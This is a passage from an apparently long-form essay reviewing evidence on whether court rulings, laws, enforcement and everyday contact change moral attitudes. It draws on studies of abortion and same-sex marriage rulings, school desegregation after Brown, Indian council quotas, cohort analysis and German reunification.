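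This is good evidence against a sudden wave of hostility, though weaker evidence against backlash as Bishin and colleagues define it, since a survey taken within days cannot detect a lasting shift. But Flores and Barclay, who questioned the same people before and after the 2013 rulings, also found no large or lasting negative reaction among the general public, according to the Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016).

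In an earlier case, *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down laws against gay sex. Support for legal gay sex in Gallup's polls fell by around 10% shortly afterwards, according to *Is the US Supreme Court a Driver of Social Change* (Harris, 2019), a review written for animal advocates. Ura reports that public support for the court's position rose in 1986, when it upheld laws against gay sex in *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Opinion moved against gay rights after both rulings, although the court decided them in opposite ways, which makes the fall after *Lawrence* harder to interpret. Perhaps any prominent case gives opponents a chance to make their argument, or something else moved opinion in those years.

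People remember much more mass backlash than researchers have found. In November 2010, Iowans voted out three of the justices who had decided *Varnum*. In *Elite-led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that leaders of anti-gay groups stirred up the opposition to gay rights, and they reject the usual account of this election as a public revolt. Their explanation is compatible with the Iowa panel, because a campaign can defeat a judge by getting existing opponents to vote even while other voters are becoming more supportive. Election results after a ruling are therefore a poor measure of whether it changed anyone's moral views.

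### Ura's model of national opinion

Studies of single rulings have found no clear pattern. Thomas Marshall compared 46 pairs of polls taken before and after Supreme Court decisions, and Ura reports that opinion moved away from the court as often as towards it. Ura thought such comparisons might cover too short a period to show how courts affect opinion, so he studied the combined effect of many decisions on American opinion from 1956 to 2009.

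He measured opinion with an index called "policy mood", which combines dozens of repeated survey questions into one annual figure for how liberal the country is. For the court, he took the decisions that reached the front page of the *New York Times* and subtracted the number of conservative ones from the number of liberal ones each year. He then kept a running total of how far each year's result was above or below the average.

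The model has a short equation. Let *M* be mood, *C* the running total of the court's decisions, and Δ the change since the previous year:

Δ*M*ₜ = *k* − 0.28*M*ₜ₋₁ − 0.09Δ*C*ₜ + 0.02*C*ₜ₋₁ + other influences

This year's change in mood depends on four things. The constant *k* and the first term pull mood back towards its usual level, closing 28% of any gap each year. The second term, the immediate response to new decisions, is negative, so a liberal decision makes the public slightly more conservative that year. The third, the delayed response to all the decisions so far, is positive. The other influences are new laws, inflation and unemployment.

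A single extra liberal decision stays in the running total for good, so its delayed effect builds up year after year until the pull back to normal balances it. Ura puts the eventual effect at 0.09 points in the court's direction. Combining his figures, the effect after *n* years is about 0.09 − 0.18 × 0.72ⁿ:

| Years after the decision | Effect on mood, in points towards the court |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 |
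| 1 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | +0.02 |
| 5 | +0.06 |
| 10 | +0.08 |

In a typical year, the court makes about five more decisions in one direction than in the other. That margin moves mood about half a point against the court at first, then eventually about half a point towards it. The effect is modest, since mood has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Decisions that did not make the front page had no significant effect.

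Marshall's polls show similar timing when sorted by date. His estimates imply that opinion shifts 7.4 percentage points against the court immediately after a decision, and that this shift shrinks by 2.2 points each year. At that rate, opinion returns to where it started after a little more than three years and then moves toward the court's position.

Ura's short-run result could occur without anyone's values changing. Political scientists often compare public opinion to a thermostat. Someone with a fixed idea of the right temperature asks for more heat in a cold room and less in a hot one. In the same way, a voter whose views on welfare have not changed may tell a pollster that the country has become too liberal, because policy has moved past the point that voter prefers. The thermostat model cannot explain the long-run move towards the court's position, which Ura interprets as a real change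 in what people want. He attributes it to the court's special standing and points out that the public reacts differently to Congress. In his model, each major liberal law eventually makes the public mood 0.26 points more conservative.

There are good reasons to be cautious about applying this to moral views. For most of the period, the mood index mainly tracked opinion on taxes and public spending, and views on abortion and gay rights began to move with it only later. The data consist of 54 annual figures, and a running total rarely changes direction, so they provide few independent tests of the long-run effect. To address the possibility that the public was influencing the court, Ura re-estimated the model using outside predictors of the court's decisions, such as how newspapers had described the justices' politics when they were nominated, and the effects came out slightly larger. But a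 national average cannot distinguish people changing their minds from younger generations replacing older ones.

### Rulings by randomly chosen judges

The best way to separate a ruling's effect from existing trends would be to decide cases by coin toss. Chen, Levonyan and Yeh found something close to this in the US federal courts of appeals, which sit below the Supreme Court and mostly cover several states each. These courts assign three judges at random to each case, and different judges tend to rule differently, so the outcome depends partly on chance.

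The economists collected 145 abortion rulings from 1971 to mid-2004, along with biographies of the judges. They found that replacing three Republican appointees with three Democratic ones raises the chance of a ruling for abortion rights by about 29 percentage points. A region that was assigned a panel of Democratic appointees by chance was therefore more likely to get such a ruling, for reasons unrelated to local opinion. The economists could then compare how people in different regions answered the General Social Survey afterwards, using only the differences in rulings that came from the chance assignment of judges.

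The table shows how much a ruling for abortion rights changed opposition to legal abortion, compared with a ruling against them. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over the reasons for an abortion. An asterisk marks a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect.

| Group and time | Ordinary regression | Judges' party, race and religion | All recorded traits of judges | Traits chosen by an algorithm |
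|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, same year | +4.8* | +21.6* | +5.6* | +8.9* |
| Republicans, two years later | −0.6 | −15.4* | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Democrats, same year | +4.0 | +5.8 | +5.1* | +2.3 |
| Democrats, two years later | +1.6 | −3.9 | +1.5 | −6.2* |

Only the last three columns use the random assignment, each in a different way. All eight estimates for the same year show more opposition to abortion after a ruling that favoured it, and five are statistically significant. This is evidence of a backlash, which appears mostly in views on discretionary abortions, where *Roe* had also divided people. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backlash gives way to acceptance within two years. Their figures support the fading of the backlash better than the shift to acceptance. After two years the extra opposition has mostly gone, but only two of the eight estimates show a significant move towards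 the court's position.

The estimated sizes are also unreliable. Different methods applied to the same answers from Republicans give estimates that differ by about 17 points in the first year and 15 points two years later. Each region has about one ruling every three years, so a few unusual panels could change the estimates substantially.

Ordinary people could learn of appeals court decisions through local newspapers, which Chen and colleagues found mentioned abortion rulings more often when there were more of them. In a 2012 draft, *Do Policies Affect Preferences*, Chen, Levonyan and Yeh also described an experiment in which they hired workers to transcribe news reports of such rulings. They concluded from the experiment and the court data together that exposure to liberal abortion rulings made opinion more conservative.

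Compared with no ruling, rulings against abortion rights had very little effect on anyone's views. This fits the weak response to *Dobbs*, although *Dobbs* was far more famous. Rulings also changed state law. Within two years of a ruling for abortion rights, states in that region were about 18 percentage points less likely to keep restrictions such as mandatory waiting periods than if the ruling had gone the other way. So people questioned two years later were responding to new laws as well as to the judges.

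### When people accept a ruling

People are most likely to accept a ruling when they have heard of it but had no strong views on the issue beforehand. Valerie Hoekstra, whose work Ura summarises, surveyed communities where Supreme Court cases had begun, because local news covers those cases heavily. She found that opinion moved somewhat towards the court's position, and suggested that it should move most easily on matters such as property rights, police searches and censorship.

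On divisive moral questions, the people who come to accept a ruling mostly belong to groups that already leaned that way. This pattern appears in Iowa and in the World Values Survey, and Catholics and Protestants divided similarly over *Roe*. A ruling may speed up a change that has begun within a group, but it seldom starts one among committed opponents. Harris reviewed 121 studies and concluded that court rulings usually have small positive effects on opinion, and that the evidence that the public influences the court is slightly stronger than the evidence that the court influences the public. In one of those studies, approval of President Obama's health-care law rose by about 0.025 on a six-point scale after the Supreme Court upheld it.

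A decision is probably also more likely to change people's views if it is made locally. Bias against gay people fell faster where states had made the decision themselves and rose where the federal court overruled them, though people in those states would have been harder to persuade anyway.

Researchers disagree about whether courts or legislatures are better at winning acceptance. Chen and colleagues cite work by Brian Wheaton, who found lasting backlash against major American social laws, including laws on same-sex marriage. They suggest that opponents may give up sooner after a court ruling, because voters can fight a statute at the next election but changing a court takes years of appointing new judges. But the European study found that attitudes improved after marriage laws. Differences between countries or methods could explain the conflicting results.

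Chen and colleagues propose more generally that resistance fades when keeping it up is harder on people than living with the decision. American opponents of abortion had churches, a political party and a steady supply of new cases to keep them going. They resisted *Roe* for 49 years, until the court overturned it.

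## How enforcement and everyday experience change values

An abortion ruling doesn't change most people's daily lives, but a rule about schools, workplaces or public offices can, including whom they sit next to and whom they take instructions from. These experiences may change their minds, whether or not they respect the judges or legislators who made the rule.

Everyday contact between groups can change attitudes. *Powerful Women* (Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2009) cites a study in which American colleges assigned roommates at random. Students who got an African-American roommate were more likely to sympathise with African Americans and to support affirmative action. They had not chosen their roommates, so their sympathy could not have caused the contact. Contact may also help explain why attitudes to gay people kept improving for years after marriage laws changed.

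A rule can change values through everyday experience only if it changes what people do. After the Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional in Brown v. Board of Education (1954), schools in the American South stayed almost completely segregated for ten years.

### Southern schools after Brown

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that laws requiring separate schools for Black and white children violated the Constitution. The eleven states of the old Confederacy, six other states and Washington, DC had such laws. A second ruling in 1955 left lower federal courts to desegregate the South one district at a time, with little guidance. By 1960, only about 3% of Southern districts had any Black pupils attending school with white pupils.

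The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg made this the central case of his book *The Hollow Hope* (1991), which argues that American courts can rarely produce social change by themselves. By his figures, about 1% of Black pupils in the South attended school with white pupils in 1963–64, nearly a decade after *Brown*. The share rose to 6% in 1965–66, 32% in 1968–69 and 91% in 1972–73.

The change came after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *Southern Schools*, by Frankenberg, Siegel-Hawley and colleagues, reports that the Act gave the Justice Department power to act against segregated districts and forbade discrimination in any district that received federal money. A school board that had ignored a judge for ten years now stood to lose part of its budget. Infoplease's *Integration* credits Title VI, the part of the Act about federal money, with the rise to 6% within a year.

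Rosenberg attributes the delay to three limits on courts. They can enforce only the rights they find in the Constitution and earlier cases, which rules out much of what reformers want. They depend on Congress and the president more than their formal independence suggests. They also have no money or police, so someone else has to carry out their decisions. Rosenberg thinks a court can overcome these limits if it has precedent on its side, support from the other branches of government, and at least no overwhelming public opposition. Even then, someone outside the court has to reward compliance or punish defiance, unless a market can supply what the ruling allows or the officials in charge want to carry out the ruling.

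The border states, such as Maryland and Missouri, support his argument. Officials there were more willing to comply with *Brown*, and by 1963–64 over half of Black pupils were in school with white ones. So the ruling did change schools where local officials were prepared to act on it.

Rosenberg's figures also allow courts a larger role than his title suggests. The share of Black pupils in school with white ones nearly tripled between 1968–69 and 1972–73, after the Supreme Court ruled in 1968 and 1969 that districts had to adopt desegregation plans that worked and could not delay any longer. He can fairly reply that by then the court had Congress's support, but Congress had also needed the court's ruling that segregation was unconstitutional. Other critics complain that his conditions are too vague to predict anything, and the list is certainly long enough that almost any successful ruling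 will meet one of them.

The third edition of *The Hollow Hope* (2023) extends the argument to later disputes. Rosenberg finds that the Supreme Court followed the public and the elites on same-sex marriage, and that officials carried out *Obergefell* because both groups supported it. He argues that *Roe* raised the number of legal abortions because there was demand for them and doctors, clinics and much of the public were willing to meet it. For the same reason, he expects *Dobbs* to make little difference to the number in the long run. He also presents evidence that American schools are becoming segregated again.

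The figures in the Civil Rights Project's *Black Segregation Matters* show this for the South. They use a stricter measure than Rosenberg, whose figures count a Black child as being in school with white children even if there are only a few of them. The table gives the share of Black pupils in the South whose schools were at least 90% non-white:

| Year | Share |
|---|---|
| 1968 | 78% |
| 1988 | 24% |
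| Latest figure | 37% |

The Civil Rights Project blames the rise on *Dowell*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision that allowed districts to end their desegregation plans. Part of the rise must have another cause, because white children now make up a smaller share of pupils and a school can become 90% non-white without anyone avoiding it. Still, if a generation of mixed schooling had made white Southerners value integration for its own sake, integration should have depended less on court orders.

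### Did the backlash help?

*Brown* changed Southern politics, but not in the way the judges intended. In a 1994 article, the legal historian Michael Klarman argued that the ruling first made white Southerners more extreme, and that their extremism later led Northerners to support civil rights laws.

After *Brown*, white voters in the South rewarded politicians who promised to resist any change in race relations, including changes unrelated to schools. Bull Connor, who ran Birmingham's police, was one of them. In 1961, activists known as Freedom Riders travelled through the South by bus to challenge segregation. According to OUPblog, Connor offered the Ku Klux Klan 15 minutes to attack them when they reached Birmingham, in exchange for its political support, and he won re-election.

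In 1963 television showed Connor's men using dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators in Birmingham. The History News Network reports that the share of Americans who called civil rights the nation's most urgent issue rose from 4% before the Birmingham protests to 52% afterwards. President Kennedy then proposed the bill that became the Civil Rights Act. Police violence against marchers in Selma, Alabama, in 1965 similarly led to the Voting Rights Act.

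Other historians had already documented how *Brown* radicalised Southern politics, and how events in Birmingham and Selma led to the two Acts. Klarman's contribution was to connect these steps. According to a review by Jonathan Rosenberg, Klarman concluded in his 2004 book, *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights*, that the court had endorsed changes already under way in American society.

The theory depends on what would have happened without *Brown*, which nobody can observe. An article on the History News Network suggests that by the early 1960s most white Southerners could probably have tolerated Black voters and desegregated buses, if *Brown* had not made every such demand look like an attack on their whole way of life. It adds that schools would almost certainly have desegregated more slowly if segregation's defenders had not turned to violence. Both guesses are plausible.

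Historians of the civil rights movement reacted angrily to Klarman's theory. Lassiter, in *Does the Supreme Court Matter?*, describes a "fierce assault" on it at a law-review symposium. One obvious problem is that nine years separate *Brown* from Birmingham, and activists spent much of that time organising. They chose to march in Birmingham partly because they expected Connor to overreact. A history that traces change from judges to angry white voters to television viewers can easily leave out these activists.

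Michael McCann, a political scientist, has a different objection to judging courts by their direct results. In *Rights at Work* (1994), he studied American campaigns to raise pay in jobs done mostly by women. Federal courts had largely rejected the legal argument behind these campaigns by the mid-1980s, but McCann found that the lawsuits had still helped organisers recruit members, attract press coverage and pressure employers. Women who had thought of low pay as a fact of life began to describe it as a violation of their rights.

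That last change is a new value interpretation, and the women adopted it without a favourable ruling. The evidence that litigation caused it is weaker, because unions that could afford a lawsuit were probably better organised to begin with. McCann and Klarman agree that the people a case mobilises can matter more than the court's order. McCann focuses on supporters and Klarman on opponents, and *Brown* probably mobilised both.

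It is also unclear how far Birmingham changed anyone's values. The 52% who called civil rights the most urgent issue may have included people who had always disapproved of segregation but had not thought about it much, and others who mainly wanted the disorder to stop. Both groups could support the same Act. Harris warns in a review that rulings can provoke substantial backlash, and advises social movements not to seek radical legal change unless they are ready to respond to it. The civil rights movement was ready, and used the opposition to its advantage.

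### When nobody reports the law-breakers

Laws often fail because people won't help enforce them. The economists Acemoglu and Jackson point out in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017) that governments depend on the public to report offences. In 2014 data on workplace fraud, tips accounted for 42% of initial detections and law enforcement agencies for 2%.

In their model, each person chooses how far to go in some harmful conduct, such as tax evasion, and then works with a partner. A law sets an upper limit. Leaving out some details, a person's payoff is:

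*U* = −*a*(*B* − *θ*)² − (1 − *a*)(*B* − *P*)² − *H* − *F*

*B* is what a person ends up doing, *θ* is what they would like to do, and *P* is what their partner does. The weight *a* is how much they care about following their own preference compared with matching their partner. *H* is the harm they suffer from everyone else's conduct. *F* is the fine, which they pay only if an official catches them or their partner reports them. Anyone caught must also reduce their behavior to the legal limit.

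A law-abiding person gains by reporting a partner who breaks the law, because the partner then behaves more like them. People who break the law themselves don't report others, for fear of an investigation. When most people break the law, few are left to report it, so breaking it becomes safer. The same law can therefore be widely obeyed in one society and widely ignored in another. A high enough fine prevents the law from being widely ignored.

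Acemoglu and Jackson then ask what happens when a government introduces a strict law all at once. In an invented example, factory owners employ children for 50 hours a week. Each new owner does business with an older one and cares only about matching that owner's hours, so *a* is practically zero. A new owner loses the square of the difference in hours. Inspectors catch one offender in a hundred, and the fine is a loss of 1,600 on the same scale. Older owners are allowed to keep the hours that were legal when they started.

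| Legal limit for new owners | Older partner's hours | Cost of obeying | Average cost of disobeying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours, at once | 50 | 400 | 20 | Everyone disobeys |
| 47 hours, first step | 50 | 9 | 16 | Everyone obeys |
| 44 hours, second step | 47 | 9 | 16 | Everyone obeys |
| 30 hours, seventh step | 32 | 4 | 16 | Everyone obeys |

With the sudden limit, an owner who obeys is 20 hours out of step with the partner and loses 20², or 400. An owner who disobeys has a 1% chance of being fined and having to cut hours anyway, for an average loss of 20. The older partner won't report the violation, because a cut to 30 hours would disrupt the partner's business too. The next owners therefore find that everyone still works children for 50 hours.

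With the gradual limit, owners lose less by obeying than by risking a fine at every step. Once one group of owners has come down to 47 hours, the next group has partners on 47 hours, so a limit of 44 is no harder for them to obey than 47 was for the group before. After seven steps the limit is 30 hours and nobody has broken the law. In the full model, where people also have preferences of their own, some start to obey a sudden law after a while, but the law-breaking never stops completely.

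In a shorter summary of their work, Acemoglu and Jackson give smoking as a real example. Governments banned it first in places such as restaurants, cinemas and bars, and later in shared and private offices. As the bans spread, smokers and non-smokers changed what they expected of each other.

In the model, one law can also undermine another. If a very strict drug law turns much of a neighbourhood into offenders, they can no longer safely report theft or gangs to the police. Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that legalising minor offences could reduce serious crime more than punishing them more harshly.

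The model fits the South only in part. The 1955 ruling let districts take their time but required no particular steps in the meantime, so it wasn't gradual tightening. The 1964 Act resembled a heavy fine more than a series of small steps, and the model predicts that a heavy fine can work. But the explanation that people don't report violations does not fit, because Black families did report them by suing their school boards, often at risk to their jobs and safety. The local officials who should have acted on their complaints were the ones breaking the law. Acemoglu and Jackson acknowledge that they leave out reprisals against people who report.

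The model also has less to do with values than the word "norms" in its title suggests, because a norm here is the conduct people expect from others, not what anyone approves of. In the example, the owners end up at 30 hours because their partners did, and their opinion of child labour plays no part. Acemoglu and Jackson mention that people's moral standards might adapt to their own conduct and to what is usual around them, but do not develop the idea.

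### Village councils that had to have a female head

India provides an unusually good test of whether people's views adapt to a rule they have to live under. A constitutional amendment of 1993 reserved a third of council seats and a third of council headships for women at each election. In the state of West Bengal, officials assigned the reserved headships by a fixed rule based on each council's serial number, so the choice of which villages had a woman as council head was effectively random. Villages had no practical way to evade the rule, since only women could stand for a reserved post.

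Beaman and colleagues studied the 165 village councils of one poor, rural district. By the time of their surveys in 2006 and 2007, these fell into four groups:

| Was the headship reserved for a woman? | Councils |
|---|---|
| Never | 74 |
| From 1998 only | 36 |
| From 2003 only | 35 |
| In both periods | 20 |

The researchers interviewed over 13,000 people in 495 villages. They played each person a recording in which a council leader answers a complaint about a broken well by asking villagers to contribute money and work. The words were the same, but half the villagers heard a man and half heard a woman. The researchers also told each villager a short story about a leader who invested in either drinking water or irrigation, and they varied the leader's sex and the choice at random. Some villagers took computer tests that measured how quickly they associated men or women with leadership,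 or with good and bad qualities. The researchers also asked people to rate their feelings about male and female leaders from 1 to 10.

The results for men were:

| Measure | Never had a reserved headship | Had one at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of a woman compared with a man who did the same thing (standard deviations) | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| Speed test: association of leadership with men | 0.11 | 0.03 |
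| Speed test: preference for male leaders | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Stated preference for male leaders (points out of 10) | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Men who had lived under a female council head no longer rated a woman's performance below a man's, and they associated leadership with men much less. But they did not like female leaders any better. The small change in the third row could easily be chance. The increase in the last row is borderline significant and came from councils where officials had reserved the headship for a woman from the scheduled castes, the groups at the bottom of India's caste system. Beaman and colleagues suggest that men were protesting against the quota.

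Women's views changed less. Women in villages without a reserved headship were not significantly biased against the recorded female leader. They were also less likely than men to know who ran their council. Men's views improved mainly among those who knew the council head's name, which suggests that men were learning from the leader they had, and not just from the law requiring a female leader.

Men rated the first women to hold reserved headships about 0.2 standard deviations below the heads of councils that had never had a reservation, even though the women built or repaired more public facilities, of similar quality, and villagers paid fewer bribes. The second time a council had a reserved headship, men rated the woman as highly as other heads. Beaman and colleagues think low expectations hurt the first women's ratings, and that their record in office raised expectations for the women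 who followed. They could not rule out that the later women were better politicians, or that parties had learned to choose more appealing candidates.

Election results changed on the same schedule. In 2008, women won about 5% of the ordinary council seats open to both sexes in places that had never had a reserved headship, and about 11% in places that had had one twice. One period with a reserved headship made no difference. The pattern was similar for headships that were open to men again. Women won 11% of these in councils with no earlier reservation and 18.5% in those with two. The figures for council seats include only 20 councils that had reserved the headship twice, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Changes in voters' attitudes may not fully explain the results, since female heads could also have encouraged other women to stand or built up contacts that helped them.

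### Changed beliefs about people

The Indian results show how someone can act differently without valuing anything new. Suppose a villager wants a council head who gets wells repaired, and believes that women can't do it. After ten years of female heads who do, he votes for a woman. He has corrected a factual belief but still judges leaders by the same standard. The slaveholding planter would have changed in the same way if he had learned that enslaved people could govern themselves.

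It would be a different change if he came to think that women have as much right to lead as men, including women who turn out to be mediocre leaders. The table has no direct measure of this. The ratings of male and female leaders come closest, but someone can dislike having a woman in charge and still think it unjust to exclude her. Beaman and colleagues interpret the unchanged ratings as a sign that preferences and social norms are much harder to shift than beliefs about who is competent. That seems right for ten years in one state where village councils worked well.

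The distinction helps predict whether a change will last. If men voted for women because they had learned that women were competent, a few bad female leaders could change their minds back, but bad leaders would not undo a belief that women have an equal right to lead. Experience can also correct only the factual mistakes behind a prejudice. White Southerners who thought that Black classmates would ruin their children's education could find out that they were wrong, but those who wanted segregated schools as an end in themselves had made no prediction that experience could disprove.

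## Change within lifetimes and change between generations

Some white Southerners never stopped supporting segregated schools, regardless of what they saw in mixed ones. If Pressman is right, moral progress mostly cannot happen until such people die. The physicist Max Planck made a similar claim about scientific theories, popularly paraphrased as "science advances one funeral at a time." Pressman's claim is testable because pollsters have asked Americans the same moral questions for about fifty years and recorded when each respondent was born.

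### Dividing a trend into two parts

In the late 1980s, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh proposed a simple way to estimate how much of a trend comes from people changing their minds and how much from generational turnover. It needs surveys that asked the same question in different years, though not of the same people. The researcher fits one equation to all the answers:

*Support* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × survey year + *b*₂ × birth year

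*b*₁ is how much support rises each year among people born at the same time. *b*₂ is how much support rises with each later year of birth within any one survey. Multiplying *b*₁ by the years between the first and last surveys gives the intracohort change. Multiplying *b*₂ by the rise in adults' average birth year gives the contribution of cohort replacement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for a reform rises from 30% in 1990 to 50% in 2010:

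| Part of the trend | Coefficient | Multiplied by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intracohort change | 0.7 points per survey year | 20 years | 14 points |
| Cohort replacement | 0.4 points per birth year | 15 birth years | 6 points |

The average birth year rose by only 15 years because the adult population got older. The two parts add up to the full 20 points here, but they may not with real data. A large discrepancy means that straight lines fit the trend poorly.

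The intracohort part is an average, so it would be zero if as many people turned against the reform as came to support it. A cohort's average can also shift without anyone changing their mind, because of immigration or because its poorer members die sooner.

The speed of replacement is limited because a population's average birth year rises by at most one year per year, unless the population is getting younger. In the example, replacement could therefore add at most 0.4 points a year.

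### Why the causes remain uncertain

A 25-year-old may disagree with a 70-year-old because she is young or because she grew up in a different era. A single survey cannot show which, and Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* recommends data covering at least 50 years. Researchers want to separate age effects, which come from growing older; period effects, which come from events that affect everyone alive; and cohort effects, which are lasting differences between people born at different times. Even with more data, they cannot fully do so, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year, and many combinations of the three effects therefore fit the same answers equally well.

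Each row of this table would produce exactly the coefficients in the invented example:

| Explanation | Effect of a year of ageing | Effect of a calendar year | Effect of being born a year later | If events stop pushing support up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events and generations | 0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | Support keeps rising, but more slowly |
| Events and ageing | −0.4 | +1.1 | 0 | Support stops rising, and falls if the population ages |
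| Ageing and generations | +0.7 | 0 | +1.1 | Nothing changes, because events played no part |

The second row has no generational differences. The young support the reform more than the old, but they will support it less as they age.

*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, a review of these methods, finds little agreement on how to use them, despite hundreds or even thousands of articles. Some researchers assume that one of the effects is absent. *Young white adults*, for example, treats the effect of ageing on Americans' racial attitudes as negligible. On that assumption, it finds no sign that the white people who came of age in the 1980s were less tolerant than those before them, although many people believed they were. Anyone who thinks that ageing changes racial attitudes has less reason to accept this result.

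Firebaugh's method can still be used to describe change within cohorts. It doesn't need to separate the effects of ageing from those of events, because both change people within their lifetimes. But it can't be used to determine whether young people will keep the views that distinguish them from older people.

### Marriage and race

American support for same-sex marriage rose from 12% in 1988 to 49% in 2012 in the General Social Survey, according to Demo Memo (2013). In a 2012 article covering the period up to 2010, the sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach attributed only about a third of the change to cohort replacement and most of the rest to change within cohorts. She told KCUR (2013) that 72% of people disapproved in 1988, and that disapproval had fallen by almost half by 2010.

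A rough calculation supports her. In 2012, 62% of adults aged 35 or younger supported same-sex marriage, compared with 30% of those aged 67 or older. The two groups are about 50 years apart, so support was about 0.64 points higher for each later birth year. Over 24 years, generational replacement could have added at most about 15 of the 37 points.

Support also rose within generations, by more than turnover can explain. Among baby boomers, born from 1946 to 1964, it rose from 14% in 1988 to 43% in 2012. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* reports a rise from 17% to 31% between 2003 and 2013 among Americans born from 1928 to 1945. The youngest of them were already in their late fifties in 2003, so this is evidence against Pressman's view that people seldom revise their morals late in life.

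When Pew asked people in 2013 why they had changed their minds about same-sex marriage, about a third said they knew someone who was gay. A quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but the first answer fits the evidence that contact between groups changes attitudes.

Same-sex marriage is probably a poor guide to how moral opinion changes in general. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld compares the change in opinion on same-sex marriage with changes in every other attitude in two long-running American surveys to see how unusual it was. He builds on Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's finding that average opinion on most questions barely changed between 1935 and 1990.

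Racial attitudes changed both within lifetimes and between generations. Firebaugh and James Davis reported in 1988 that anti-Black prejudice among white Americans had declined from 1972 to 1984, partly because people changed their minds and partly because younger cohorts were less prejudiced. Between 2014 and 2020, white Americans became more likely to say that discrimination holds Black people back, and generational turnover can explain only part of that change.

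Researchers now have trouble measuring some of these attitudes because so few people admit to the old view. The data scientist Downey, who also separates cohort and period effects on racial attitudes in *You Would Choose Now*, points out that fewer than 4% of respondents in 2010 said they would not vote for a Black presidential candidate. If 1% of respondents had misunderstood the question or had their answer misrecorded, they would make up a quarter of that group. Some people may also react badly to a question that seems dated. Small differences between recent cohorts on such questions therefore mean little.

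### Do adults' views settle early?

Cohort averages cannot show which individuals changed or whether their changes lasted. To find out, Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested 183 survey items on attitudes and behaviour. They used General Social Survey data from 2006 to 2014, for which interviewers questioned the same adults three times, two years apart.

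They compared two ideas about how people answer. People may update, starting from their previous view and adjusting it to what has happened since, so that a change tends to last. Or they may have a settled disposition, from which they depart only briefly because of the week's news or a misread question. If people update, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does. If they are settled, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey's equation measures the difference:

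Expected third answer = *α* + *β*[*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

*β* shows how predictable people are overall. *φ* is 0.5 if their views are settled, and it moves towards 1 if they update.

One item asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the group, or 129 people, should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The real number is probably closer to 37, which is still under 2%, because 37 lasting converts plus half of the other 220 people makes 147.

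About 40% of the items (75 of 183) showed no sign of lasting change, including many questions about abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. Most of the others showed very little. The amount of lasting change differed by age on 22 items, and on most of these younger people changed more. For example, people over 30 made no lasting changes in how liberal or conservative they considered themselves. Older people changed more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which people may not think hard about until it concerns them.

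There were several exceptions to the general stability:

- All six items on gay rights showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians, including President Obama, came out for same-sex marriage.
- People of all ages changed their party, and usually stayed changed. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that public commitments last because other people help to maintain them, as when someone joins a church and makes friends there.
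- Confidence in the leaders of the federal government's executive branch changed most of all, but mainly because a new president took office between interviews.

Support for another liberal cause, legalising marijuana, also grew in these years, but in a different way. Few adults changed their minds about it in a lasting way, so Kiley and Vaisey attribute the trend mainly to cohort replacement.

If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the constant *α* absorbs the shift and *φ* doesn't change, so the method can miss a moral trend. Random errors in the answers also push *φ* towards 0.5, which makes people look more settled than they are. Small changes can also add up. If a different 1% of adults changed their minds in the same direction every two years, a fifth would have done so after 40 years.

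A later analysis of more than 500 questions from the same interviews, using a different statistical method, found even stronger evidence for settled dispositions, but it covers the same few years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that the results of short studies like these conflict with growing evidence that people's attitudes change after major life events. The paper uses six longer-running panels and a model that allows for both early influences and later change. Adults' moral views are probably less fixed than four years of interviews suggest, though the interviews rule out frequent, lasting changes of mind on most subjects.

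### East and West Germans after reunification

The American interviews began at age 18, so they missed the years in which many views seem to form. Germany shows what can happen when people live under different institutions from childhood. The country split after the Second World War, and East Germans lived under communism until 1990, when they adopted the West's political and economic system.

*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln 2006, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2007) compared East and West Germans in 1997 and 2002, using a national survey that asked who should provide financial security for families, the unemployed, the sick, the old and people needing care. Most Germans presumably agreed that someone should look after these people, so the question was largely about what that shared value requires of the state.

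In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to hold the state mostly or wholly responsible. About a quarter of this gap reflected the East's dependence on money from the rest of the country. Part of the gap may also come from a factual belief, since East Germans were more likely to think that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out.

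About 3 million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who most disliked a powerful state may have been the most eager to go. Their departure cannot explain the whole gap between East and West Germans' views of the state, because the gap narrowed among the same individuals after 1990.

The gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points in five years. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that, at this pace, the two populations would think alike 20 to 40 years after reunification. The convergence was on average about a third smaller among people who had answered in both years, so the researchers concluded that about two-thirds of the overall convergence came from individuals changing their minds and one-third from generational turnover.

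Their results by age are hard to reconcile with the idea that values form only in youth. If so, East Germans born by 1930, who were about 19 or older when the communist state was founded, should have resembled West Germans of the same age. But the gaps between East and West in this group were among the largest, from 21 to 49 points depending on the question. Among people born after 1975, who were at most about 14 when the Wall fell, the gaps were only 3 to 11 points. East Germans' views seem to have depended on how many years they had lived under communism, including as adults.

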